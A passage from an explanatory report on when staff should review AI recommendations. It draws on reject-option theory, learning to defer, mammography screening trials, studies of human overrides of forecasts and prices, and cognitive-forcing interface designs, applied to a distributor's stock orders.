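The detection rate also depends on where the company puts the line. A lower threshold gives planners more orders to check and a smaller share of errors among them, and both tend to reduce attention. Suppose the company reacts to an embarrassing mistake by lowering the threshold, so that the queue grows from 1,050 orders to 2,000 and contains 140 errors instead of 120. If *d* falls from 0.6 to 0.5 as a result, planners check almost twice as many orders but catch 70 errors instead of 72.

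So the company needs to measure *d*, which it can do by planting errors and counting how many the planners catch. A guess is likely to be too high, since people who have been misled by software often don't know it. The company should also time how long each look takes. A complacent planner probably spends less than four minutes on each, and in the table a shorter look offsets much of the rise in the threshold.

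### Chow's rule

The basic idea predates today's decision support. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system with a reject option, meaning that it can decline to answer. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out, if each error carries a penalty of 1 and each refusal a smaller penalty *r*, the system should answer only if the probability of its most likely answer is above 1 − *r*. With two possible answers, *r* has to be below 0.5, because random guessing would carry an average penalty of only 0.5.

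If *r* is 0.2, the system answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and hands over everything in between. The recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model follows the same rule.

If the reviewer is perfect (*d* = 1 and *f* = 0), the distributor's formula reduces to Chow's rule, and the threshold is *c*/*L*, which is 4/500 or 0.8%. The real threshold is two and a half times as high because planners miss errors and spoil good orders. Someone who sets a cut-off with Chow's rule and counts only the cost of the reviewer's time will therefore send reviewers too many cases.

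### Training a model to decide who decides

Chow's rule depends on how doubtful the machine's answer is, but not on whether the person would do better. Learning to defer adds this comparison. Engineers train a model both to make predictions and to choose which cases go to a person instead. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard version, in which the best policy is to hand over a case when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. Under this policy, the model should keep even a very doubtful case if the person is likely to do worse on it.

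Most of these systems treat the person's accuracy as fixed, which can be badly wrong. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A system that uses only the daily average will send such readers too few cases early in the morning and too many later.

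Mou and colleagues built a version that tracks these changes and tested it on simulated people. In one test, the simulated person's accuracy at labelling pictures followed that of a real annotator, who got much worse after about 30 images. The standard method was right on 90.4% of the pictures and the new one on 93.7%. For two other annotators, the gains were about two points and one point. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, but with only 200 answers from each, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

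Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all information about the person's recent results lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, though that information mattered more when the person didn't follow the pattern. If planners' attention also declines at regular times, the distributor could get much of the benefit by sending them fewer doubtful orders late in the day.

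Applying this directly has two problems. In learning to defer, the person decides the case afresh, but a planner sees the software's recommendation first. A planner's unaided accuracy is therefore not the same as *d*, and a model of tiredness doesn't account for the tendency to follow a recommendation that is usually right. The system also gets data on the person's accuracy only from cases it hands over, so if it rarely defers, it has too little data to detect when the person has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to collect that data. They also warn that employers could use these records to monitor individual workers, and want the records used only to decide who handles a case.

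### When a confidence score misleads

The formula needs *p*, but the software supplies only a confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. For example, about 980 of every 1,000 recommendations scored at 98% should be correct. If only 940 are, the chance of an error is 6%, not 2%, and the company is following orders that it should check.

A score doesn't need to be accurate everywhere, as long as it puts each case on the correct side of the line. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when *r* is 0.2, Chow's rule gives the same result for probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96, because both are above 0.8. This helps the distributor less, because its line is at 98%. There, if a score is four points too high, the true error rate can be three times what the score implies.

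A score can also be right on average and wrong for particular groups. Suppose 1,000 orders each have a score of 98% and 20 of them are wrong, which matches the score. If 12 of the errors are among 200 orders for fresh food and 8 are among 800 orders for tins, the error rates are 6% and 1%. Planners should check the fresh food orders and accept the orders for tins, but the score is the same for both.

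A single cut-off assumes that the score is equally well calibrated for every kind of case, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Another remedy is to correct the score within each group and keep one cut-off. Both remedies need enough past errors in every group, which may take months to collect for a small product range.

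Calibration is measured on past cases, so it can fail when conditions change. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a system to decline a case. The first is ambiguity, where the evidence doesn't clearly favour one answer. A confidence score can often detect this. The second is novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. The model then has to extrapolate, and its confidence score may not fall. One solution is a separate filter that compares each new case with the training data before the model makes a prediction. The distributor's trigger for new products is a crude version of such a filter.

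Some changes would get past such a filter too. If a rival chain closes and demand doubles in three towns, the first orders after the closure will look ordinary, and the software will recommend the usual quantities with its usual confidence. The company will discover the problem only by comparing recent recommendations with what the shops then sold.

Updating the software can also change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a program that scores Norwegian mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. An unchanged rule of "two readers for a score of 10" would have had a different effect after the update.

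### When there isn't enough time

If 2,000 orders a week exceed the threshold but planners can check only 1,000, the company should rank them by the expected gain from checking and work down the list until time runs out. The expected gain depends on the size of the possible loss as well as the chance of error, so an order with a 1% chance of losing €5,000 (an expected loss of €50) should come before one with a 5% chance of losing €500 (an expected loss of €25).

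When orders have similar value, limited time raises the threshold for checking. Suppose the last order that planners have time to check has a 5% chance of being wrong. Checking it gains about €9 after paying for the planner's time, so the company could pay up to about €13 to check one more similar order without losing money. A manager can use this figure when considering whether to cut or expand the team.

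Researchers have also studied cases where nobody can put a price on a human review. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) caps the share of cases that the system hands to a reviewer, which suits a workplace where reviewer capacity is the main constraint. Chow worked out the best rule for this version in 1957. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses another option, where the organisation sets a maximum error rate for the cases it doesn't check and automates as many as it can within that limit. This is probably easier to explain to a board than a formula with five inputs, but it treats a €20 mistake and a €5,000 mistake alike unless the organisation weights them.

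The right threshold can vary within a day. If fifty orders are already waiting for review an hour before a supplier's cut-off, adding another delays or rushes the rest. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore makes the penalty for handing over a case depend on the state of the queue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) takes account of how much work the person has already done, and sets both a minimum and a maximum for their share of the cases. A minimum would keep planners in practice and keep producing evidence about how well they check.

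### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

Breast screening provides the best test of a line like this. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Very few women screened have cancer, so the second radiologist usually confirms that nothing is wrong. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, researchers used an AI risk score to decide which mammograms got a second reader.

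In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the trial's design and its results for the first 80,033 women. The trial randomly assigned half of the women to ordinary double reading. For the other half, commercial software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Readers could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after first reading the examination without them. Readers were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

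| First 80,033 women | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Screen readings | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women recalled | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings. The difference in cancers found was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), so at this stage the trial was stronger evidence that detection hadn't fallen than that it had risen. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the detection rates for the full trial as 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000.

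The saving in a radiologist's week is smaller than 44%, because reading a screening mammogram takes only 30 to 60 seconds and radiologists at breast centres have a lot of other work. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that even halving the number of readings would have a low to moderate effect on total workload in Norway.

The risk score sorted the women very well. Of the 2,875 with a score of 10, one in 14 had a cancer that the readers found, compared with about one in 5,000 of the 30,464 with scores of 1 to 7. The women who scored 10 made up 7% of the total and had 85% of the detected cancers. This group was smaller than planned, because the software's makers had set the scale to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. A hospital that budgets for second readers should therefore check the scale against its own patients.

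These figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit of a second reading. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one per 2,300 second readings. If these extra cancers are spread across the scores in the same way as the other cancers, a second reading finds one more cancer per 190 examinations in the top group and one per 14,000 in the other groups. It is hard to think of a value for *L* that would justify using a scarce radiologist's time for second readings outside the top group.

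The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They are the closest thing in screening to uncaught errors. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defined success in advance as at most 20% more interval cancers with AI support than without it.

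*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, in a trial of nearly 106,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its target but did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with double reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

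Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, not from fewer appearing later. The gain is worth less than it looks if some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. This is a particular concern for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Reassuringly, the gain held for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones.

The trial's evidence on complacency is much less clear. Lång and colleagues expected the score to influence readers and designed the trial to use that influence, hoping that a low score would make readers less likely to raise false alarms and a high score would make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. They concluded from the unchanged false positive rate that the AI had not introduced a harmful bias. But a reader who trusts low scores too much will miss cancers, which doesn't raise the false positive rate.

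The interval cancers are better evidence on this point and suggest that any complacency did not make the whole system much worse. Readers may still have paid less attention to low-scoring examinations, and the software's help on high-scoring ones may have made up for it. The trial simultaneously changed the number of readers, showed them a score and marked suspicious areas, so its results can't separate these effects or provide a value of *d* for cases where the software is wrong.

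The trial's conditions were also favourable. Fifteen of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and it lasted less than two years. Before each session, every radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read with AI or without it. This gave them regular practice at reading unaided, which planners who use the software every day wouldn't get. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow over time.

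### Germany's "normal" tag and safety net

In the PRAIM study in Germany, two radiologists still read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software tagged 56.7% of the examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If the radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted a second look. The alert appeared only after the radiologist had reached a verdict, which limited the software's influence on that first verdict.

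Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women where at least one of the two radiologists used the AI, compared with 5.7 where neither did. Recall rates were about the same. These figures are adjusted, which matters a great deal because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The result held under several other methods of adjustment, but this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Some of the authors worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

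Radiologists seem to have thought about the safety net's alerts rather than automatically obeying or ignoring them. They saw 2,233 alerts and changed their verdict after 1,077, or about half, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, although the other reader might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts also marked cancers.

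Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The difference could reflect complacency, a sensible use of time, or normal images being easier to read. Reading times without the AI would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers had no way to measure them.

By the formula, even 16 seconds may be hard to justify. In the AI group, examinations tagged "normal" led to 1,905 recalls and only 20 cancer diagnoses, so about 94 women without cancer had further tests for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Whether to stop reading them depends on how the harm of a missed cancer compares with the harm of 94 false alarms.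 It also depends on how attentive the readers were, because the calculation leaves out cancers that both they and the software missed.

The published counts weakly suggest that readers who saw the tag were less effective. Among examinations the software classed as normal, the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891, or 0.13 per 1,000, and the comparison group found 25 in 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. But both groups sent about 5% of these examinations for discussion with colleagues, which isn't what one would expect if readers in the AI group had stopped looking. With only 45 cancers and no random assignment, the gap could easily come from chance or from differences between the women. Some radiologists in the comparison group may also have seen the tag in their list before they switched viewers. The follow-up planned after two to three years should be more informative if it counts the interval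 cancers among tagged examinations in each group.

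## When human changes help and harm: evidence from forecasting, pricing and warehouses

The threshold for a second look uses one detection rate and one false override rate for all of a planner's changes. But researchers who studied the changes staff made in real companies found that some kinds help often enough to be worth a planner's time, while others do more harm than good.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) covers 66,068 sales forecasts from a retailer and from makers of drugs, food and household products. At each company, software predicted a product's sales for the next week or month, and staff from departments such as marketing and production met to decide whether to change the figure. They changed 19% of the forecasts, or nearly 13,000. The manufacturers changed most of theirs and the retailer about one in ten. The table gives the average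 error as a percentage of actual sales, excluding the most extreme values.

| What staff did | Software's error | Error after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers: left alone | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Manufacturers: raised | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers: cut | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer: left alone | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Retailer: raised | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer: cut | 40.9% | 28.5% |

### Staff choose what to change

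Staff improved a forecast only if its error was smaller than that of the software's original. Comparing the forecasts staff changed with the ones they left alone gives the wrong answer twice in this table. The manufacturers' raised forecasts had a smaller average error than the untouched ones (39.6% against 60.5%), but the software's error on those same forecasts had been only 29.1%, so raising them made them worse. At the retailer, the forecasts that staff cut were less accurate than the untouched ones, even though cutting them had removed about 30% of the original error.

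Comparing changed cases with unchanged ones creates a selection problem. Staff change the cases that look unusual to them, so the two groups differ before anyone makes a change.

Human changes to forecasts are the easiest to evaluate, because changing a forecast has little direct effect on what customers buy. A company that keeps the software's original forecast can compare both versions with the same sales. Changes to stock orders are harder to evaluate. If a planner cuts an order from 120 cases to 80 and the shops sell all 80, the company never learns whether they would have sold 120. Price changes are harder still, because nobody sees what would have sold at the other price. A fair test then requires choosing at random which changes take effect.

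Either method requires a record of what the software proposed. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advisers who use an algorithm, recommends keeping the algorithm's outputs along with descriptions of how staff used them. It also suggests assigning advisers to students at random, to help separate the effect of the adviser's discretion from that of the tool. The distributor's plan records the planner's final quantity and reason. It should also store the software's original quantity, because without it the company can't tell whether its planners' changes helped.

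### Cuts help more than increases

In the forecasting data, cutting forecasts reduced the average error at both the manufacturers and the retailer, and raising them increased it. At the manufacturers, raising forecasts slightly lowered the median error, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very bad increases caused most of the rise in the average. At the retailer, raising forecasts doubled even the median error.

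Percentage errors also favour cuts, because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100% of sales, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. But cuts still did better when judged by how often staff moved the forecast in the right direction, which avoids this problem. When the retailer's staff made a smaller increase, sales turned out above the software's forecast only 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss, compared with 61% for larger increases. They chose the right direction for 77% of small cuts and 82% of large ones. The manufacturers' results had the same pattern but were less extreme, with staff choosing the right direction for 55% of small increases and 74% of large ones.

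Fildes and his co-authors took the size of a change as a sign of how good the information behind it was, since people tend to make big changes only when they feel sure. Under a reaction plan, planners could therefore skip small increases, which saves them time and avoids some errors.

Large increases need a different rule, because they are often in the right direction but too big. An increase improves a forecast only if it is less than twice as big as it should have been. Suppose the software forecasts 100 cases, a planner raises that to 160 and the shops sell 120. The planner's change has doubled the error from 20 cases to 40. If the company had accepted only half of the increase, the forecast would have been 130 and the error 10. A company with a year of records can estimate how far its planners usually overshoot and scale down their increases accordingly.

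The journal version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), also found that increases were much less likely than cuts to improve accuracy, and attributes this to a general bias towards optimism. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) does the same on a larger scale, pooling about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Cuts usually helped, particularly large ones, and increases were more likely to do harm. A statistical correction for the planners' bias improved the results.

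The 2025 analysis also found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the software didn't have. This is more damaging to the case for human review, because such information is the usual reason for letting planners change a forecast. They seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. In a talk on the subject, Fildes and Goodwin say that a large error in the previous forecast is one thing that prompts people to change the next one.

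A planner who orders extra may be guarding against a shortage rather than making a mistake, since running out of milk may cost a shop more than having some left over. Fildes and his co-authors reply that restocking systems assume an unbiased forecast, so inflating it raises costs. The safety margin belongs in the stock calculation, where everyone can see it. This is right for forecasts, but the distributor's planners change the order itself, so the company should score their changes by cost and not by forecasting error alone.

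The other complication is that the retailer's software was poor. Using the previous week's sales as the forecast would have been more accurate, on average, than either the software or the staff. Even where staff improved the forecast by lowering it, the error was 28.5%, compared with 24.5% if they had used the previous week's sales. Some of their changes probably corrected errors that better software would have avoided.

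### Spare parts and fashion prices

Whether human changes help can also depend on a product's life stage. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested the effect of letting merchants at a car-parts retailer override the company's software. Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6%. The merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products.

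A likely explanation is that a growing product has a short sales history, so the software has little data, while a merchant may know which cars are about to need the part. For an established product, the sales history already contains most of the relevant information. The distributor's plan sends new products for a second look, and this result suggests continuing to do so until sales level off. However, the result comes from one retailer, and a definition of "growing" that suits brake pads may not suit yoghurt.

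In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024), Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report two larger experiments at Zalando, an online fashion shop. Zalando's software sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers who specialise in one kind of clothing can override it. They can only lower the price and must apply the same discount in every country. Without telling the managers, the company blocked their overrides for randomly chosen groups of products and allowed them for others.

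The first experiment covered about 33,000 products and blocked only the overrides that looked least promising. The researchers used the company's forecasts to predict the profit margin at the manager's price and at the software's price, ranked the overrides by the difference, and chose the bottom half. Blocking these cut revenue by 60% but more than tripled profit. The rise is so large partly because the clothes were heavily discounted, so profit must have been small to begin with.

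The second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked every override in the test group. Among products that managers had tried to discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. However, blocking the better-rated half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the lower-rated half seemed to raise it, though not significantly. A company that looked only at the average might have concluded that its managers' overrides made no difference to profit.

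Each experiment lasted about two weeks, which is short compared with a fashion season. A manager may discount a coat to clear it before spring, and blocking that discount can look profitable until the company has to clear the leftover coats. The results are therefore stronger evidence that overrides differ in quality than that the ones that looked bad after two weeks would still look bad at the end of the season.

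The distributor could rate its planners' changes in the same way, but should be careful about blocking them automatically. If a planner corrected the order for tinned tomatoes, the software would still be using the old pack size, so it would predict a severe shortage and rate the change as terrible. A poor rating would be a good reason to ask the planner for evidence, or to have a colleague check the change, before the order goes out.

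### What prompts an override

These results favour fewer overrides. Research at the fashion chain Zara suggests instead finding out why people override the software and addressing those reasons.

Zara's software recommends price cuts during clearance sales, and a manager for each country makes the final decision. A pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, but when the company introduced the software more widely, managers often ignored it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, report that in the winter 2010 sale, managers followed 61% of the software's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46% in countries with franchises. The software's median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged that week, while the managers' median decision was to cut it by 20%.

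Incentives don't explain this, since managers earned more when revenue was higher. Before the software arrived, their rule of thumb was to mark down anything that would not sell out by the end of the sale, and they seem to have kept using it. For each additional week a product would take to sell out, managers in countries with Zara-owned shops were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation. The new screen copied the layout of the old reports, so it still prominently displayed stock and speed of sales.

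When they had more prices to set, managers in Zara-owned countries departed from the recommendations more often, while franchise managers did so slightly less often. Busy managers seem to have fallen back on a shortcut, which was the old rule in Zara-owned countries and the software in franchises.

Zara then changed the screen twice. In 2011 it added a measure of the revenue that the software was trying to maximise, which had no significant effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, so that managers could compare the two. The rate at which franchise managers followed the software then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in Zara-owned countries.

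This evidence is weaker than an experiment, because every country got the new screen at once and the comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Among franchise managers, those who had followed the software least increased their rate of following it by 15 points, while the rate for those who had followed it most fell by 5. Some of that would be expected by chance, since groups picked for extreme scores tend to move towards the average. Following the software more often also isn't a benefit in itself. The Zara pilot gave good reason to think that it would raise revenue there, but a distributor's planner who follows every recommendation catches no errors.

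At Alibaba's warehouses, researchers changed the software's instructions instead of the screen. The software told packers which box to use and in what order to pack it, and packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*. Sometimes the packer had information that the software lacked and found a better solution. At other times the packer couldn't or wouldn't follow a complicated instruction exactly, for example when a tight arrangement in a small box was too fiddly. Overall, the departures slowed packing.

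The researchers trained a model to predict when packers would switch to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised test, the switching rate for those packages fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. So when people keep making the same change, a reaction plan should have the company consider changing the recommendation. If the distributor's planners keep rounding 47 cases up to 48 because a pallet holds 48, the software's recommendations should account for pallet size.

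Some good recommendations will look wrong. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri analyse an online game in which players ran a kitchen after its best cook had left. The most useful tip was to have the server, who was slow at cooking, cook two of the four burgers. Between 24% and 48% of players followed it, compared with 83% to 88% for a more intuitive but less useful tip. Some players thought the server tip made no sense. Others tried it once, did badly because they hadn't worked out how to fit it into the rest of their plan, and gave up on it. A planner who follows an odd-looking recommendation and sees the stock run out may also give up on such advice, even if it was right on average.

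A log that compares only order quantities would not show changes in timing. According to *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers in one field experiment repeatedly delayed orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders that it had not recommended.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better.

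| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 (not significant) |

AI usually helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. Approving stock orders falls into the two least favourable rows, because it is a choice between options and the software is probably better than the planners at most of it.

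In two tasks from a single study, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but the experiments didn't test this directly.

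The arithmetic shows how demanding this is. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and people have detection rate *d* and false override rate *f*, the combination is right in a share

$$a + (1-a)\,d - a\,f$$

The combination beats the AI only if *d*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With the bird pictures, people had to be about three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, and they easily exceeded that. They must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. At the distributor, where *a* is 98%, planners who review every order have to be 49 times as likely to change a wrong order as a right one. If they catch 60% of the errors, they add more errors than they remove once they spoil more than about 1.2% of the good orders. In the second-look queue, where 120 of 1,050 orders are wrong, the required ratio falls to about eight, so at the same 60%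 catch rate they can spoil up to 7.7% of the good orders. This calculation treats all errors as equally costly, but it adds to the case for sorting orders first.

The evidence also suggests comparing people and software on each kind of case, as learning to defer does, instead of only overall. The merchants at the car-parts retailer did worse than the software in general but better on growing products. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro and her co-authors studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. Their average result was positive, but three experiments are far too few to settle the question.

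*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides some further support for dividing the work between people and AI. In its online fact-checking experiment, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's predictions.

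The meta-analysis is an imperfect guide to practice because results varied enormously between experiments, and many participants were crowdworkers or students with no outside knowledge to contribute, unlike a planner who has just spoken to a supplier. AI has also improved much since 2023. If it now beats people on more tasks, the pattern in the table implies that leaving the final decision to a person will more often make results worse. In the experiments, explanations and confidence scores, which designers often add to help people decide when to trust an AI, made no significant difference on average.

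### Fewer overrides or better ones

Restricting overrides makes the most sense for established products, where the software has plenty of data and planners seldom add anything. When people keep overriding the software for a reason the company can identify, such as a misleading screen or an impractical instruction, the company has the most to gain from fixing that cause. Another reason to improve what prompts overrides is that planners sometimes know more than the software. Van der Staak, Basten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Light-touch forecasting* that even with advances in AI, a company still can't give its software all the information a planner has.

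A reaction plan can do both by requiring people to give the fact behind a change. At the distributor, a planner who wants to increase the order for an established product might have to name something that the software lacks, such as a street festival next weekend. "Demand feels strong" would not be enough. The company can later compare the changes made for each type of reason with what the shops sold, stop accepting the types that don't help, and add the most useful facts to the software. A limit on the number of changes would be much cruder, because it would discourage a planner from correcting the order for tomatoes as much as from topping up the order for paper bags.

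Planners will learn which reasons get accepted, so the reasons need checking too. Alternatively, a model can use past orders to predict where planners are likely to help, without relying on what they write. *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning* (Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg, 2025) applied this approach to four years of purchasing orders from a maker of materials-handling equipment. Planners there adjusted 3.5% of recommendations, according to slides by Imdahl, and some of their adjustments made things worse. The model automated about 84% of recommendations and kept about three times as many of the planners' improvements as automating the same share at random would have.

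Random automation would have kept about 16% of the improvements, so the model probably kept around half. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the lost improvements were worth and what the planners did with the time they saved. As with learning to defer, the model gets no new evidence from cases that people don't see. Imdahl and her co-authors therefore included the value of learning when setting the cut-off, so that planners still see some orders that would otherwise go through automatically. With this allowance, the model's predictions stayed reliable over time even though the mix of orders changed substantially.

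## Making the second look an independent judgement

A reaction plan can send the order for 1,200 cases of tinned tomatoes to a planner, but it can't make the planner judge the order. If the screen shows "1,200" above a button marked "Approve", the planner will probably start from that number and look for reasons it could be right, such as a promotion. This is anchoring, which *Suicide Risk Assessments* defines as giving too much weight to the first piece of information about a topic. That critique of risk scoring in psychiatry argues that a rating can also influence later meetings with the same patient. A colleague who countersigns the order has two anchors, the software's number and the first planner's approval.

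Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, measured how much a wrong recommendation can sway people's decisions. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. The researchers had a simulated AI suggest replacing the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. On those meals, people working without the AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for people who saw the wrong suggestion straight away, with an explanation.

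Several procedures try to get the reviewer's own judgement despite this pull.

| Procedure | What the reviewer sees, in order | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | The evidence; then, after entering an answer, the recommendation | First answer, confidence, final answer |
| Delay | The evidence; then, after a fixed wait, the recommendation | Time of the reveal, final answer |
| On request | The evidence; the recommendation only after a click | Whether and when the reviewer asked, final answer |
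| Blind double reading | Two people see only the evidence; a third sees both answers if they differ | Both answers, the third person's decision and reason |
| Reasons both ways | The evidence and the recommendation together | The fact behind an acceptance or a rejection |
| Source checklist | A short list of blank boxes; then the recommendation | Each value and where the reviewer found it |

### Deciding first, waiting and asking

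In a decide-first procedure, the planner sees the plan's usual evidence for the tomatoes, but not the software's recommendation of 1,200. The planner enters a quantity, say 120, and how sure they are of it. The software locks that entry and only then shows its recommendation. If the two quantities are close, the order goes through. If they are far apart, the planner looks again and enters a final quantity with a reason.

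Researchers have long used this sequence in experiments. In a typical version, from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people state an answer and their confidence both before and after the AI's advice. Comparing the two answers shows how far the advice moved the person, which an ordinary approval log can't show. Without the lock, a planner could look at the recommendation and then go back and enter a matching "first" answer.

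*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) gives some idea of how much answering before seeing a recommendation protects people from a wrong one. Participants made decisions about simulated medical emergencies against a countdown, and a recommendation appeared partway through. When the recommendation was wrong, 29 answers that were already right stayed right, and two switched to wrong ones. Of the 12 answers that people first gave after seeing the wrong recommendation, six were wrong. The numbers are very small, and people who answered late may have found the case harder, so the comparison is only suggestive.

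A delay hides the recommendation for a fixed time in the hope that the planner will form a view while waiting, but the planner may just answer email instead. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work on pauses in conversations with AI, in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and found it a burden when there was too much. An on-request design shows the recommendation only when the planner clicks to see it, which avoids the resentment that unwanted advice can cause. But if the planner clicks within a second on every order, the design becomes an ordinary approval screen, so the company should record when each click happens.

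Deciding first can also make people anchor on their own answer. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out that the person and the software still analyse the case separately, and the person then has to make sense of the software's output. This could make decisions worse where people already give good advice too little weight. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists under-responded to an AI that, working alone, outperformed about three-quarters of them. A radiologist who has just committed to an answer may be even less willing to change it.

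### What forced reflection achieved

Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing, because they make people think about a decision before they can make it. Buçinca and her co-authors tested three of them on the meals: deciding first, waiting 30 seconds, and seeing the suggestion only on request.

| Share who found the right ingredient | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
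| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI's suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forced reflection | 57% | 27% |

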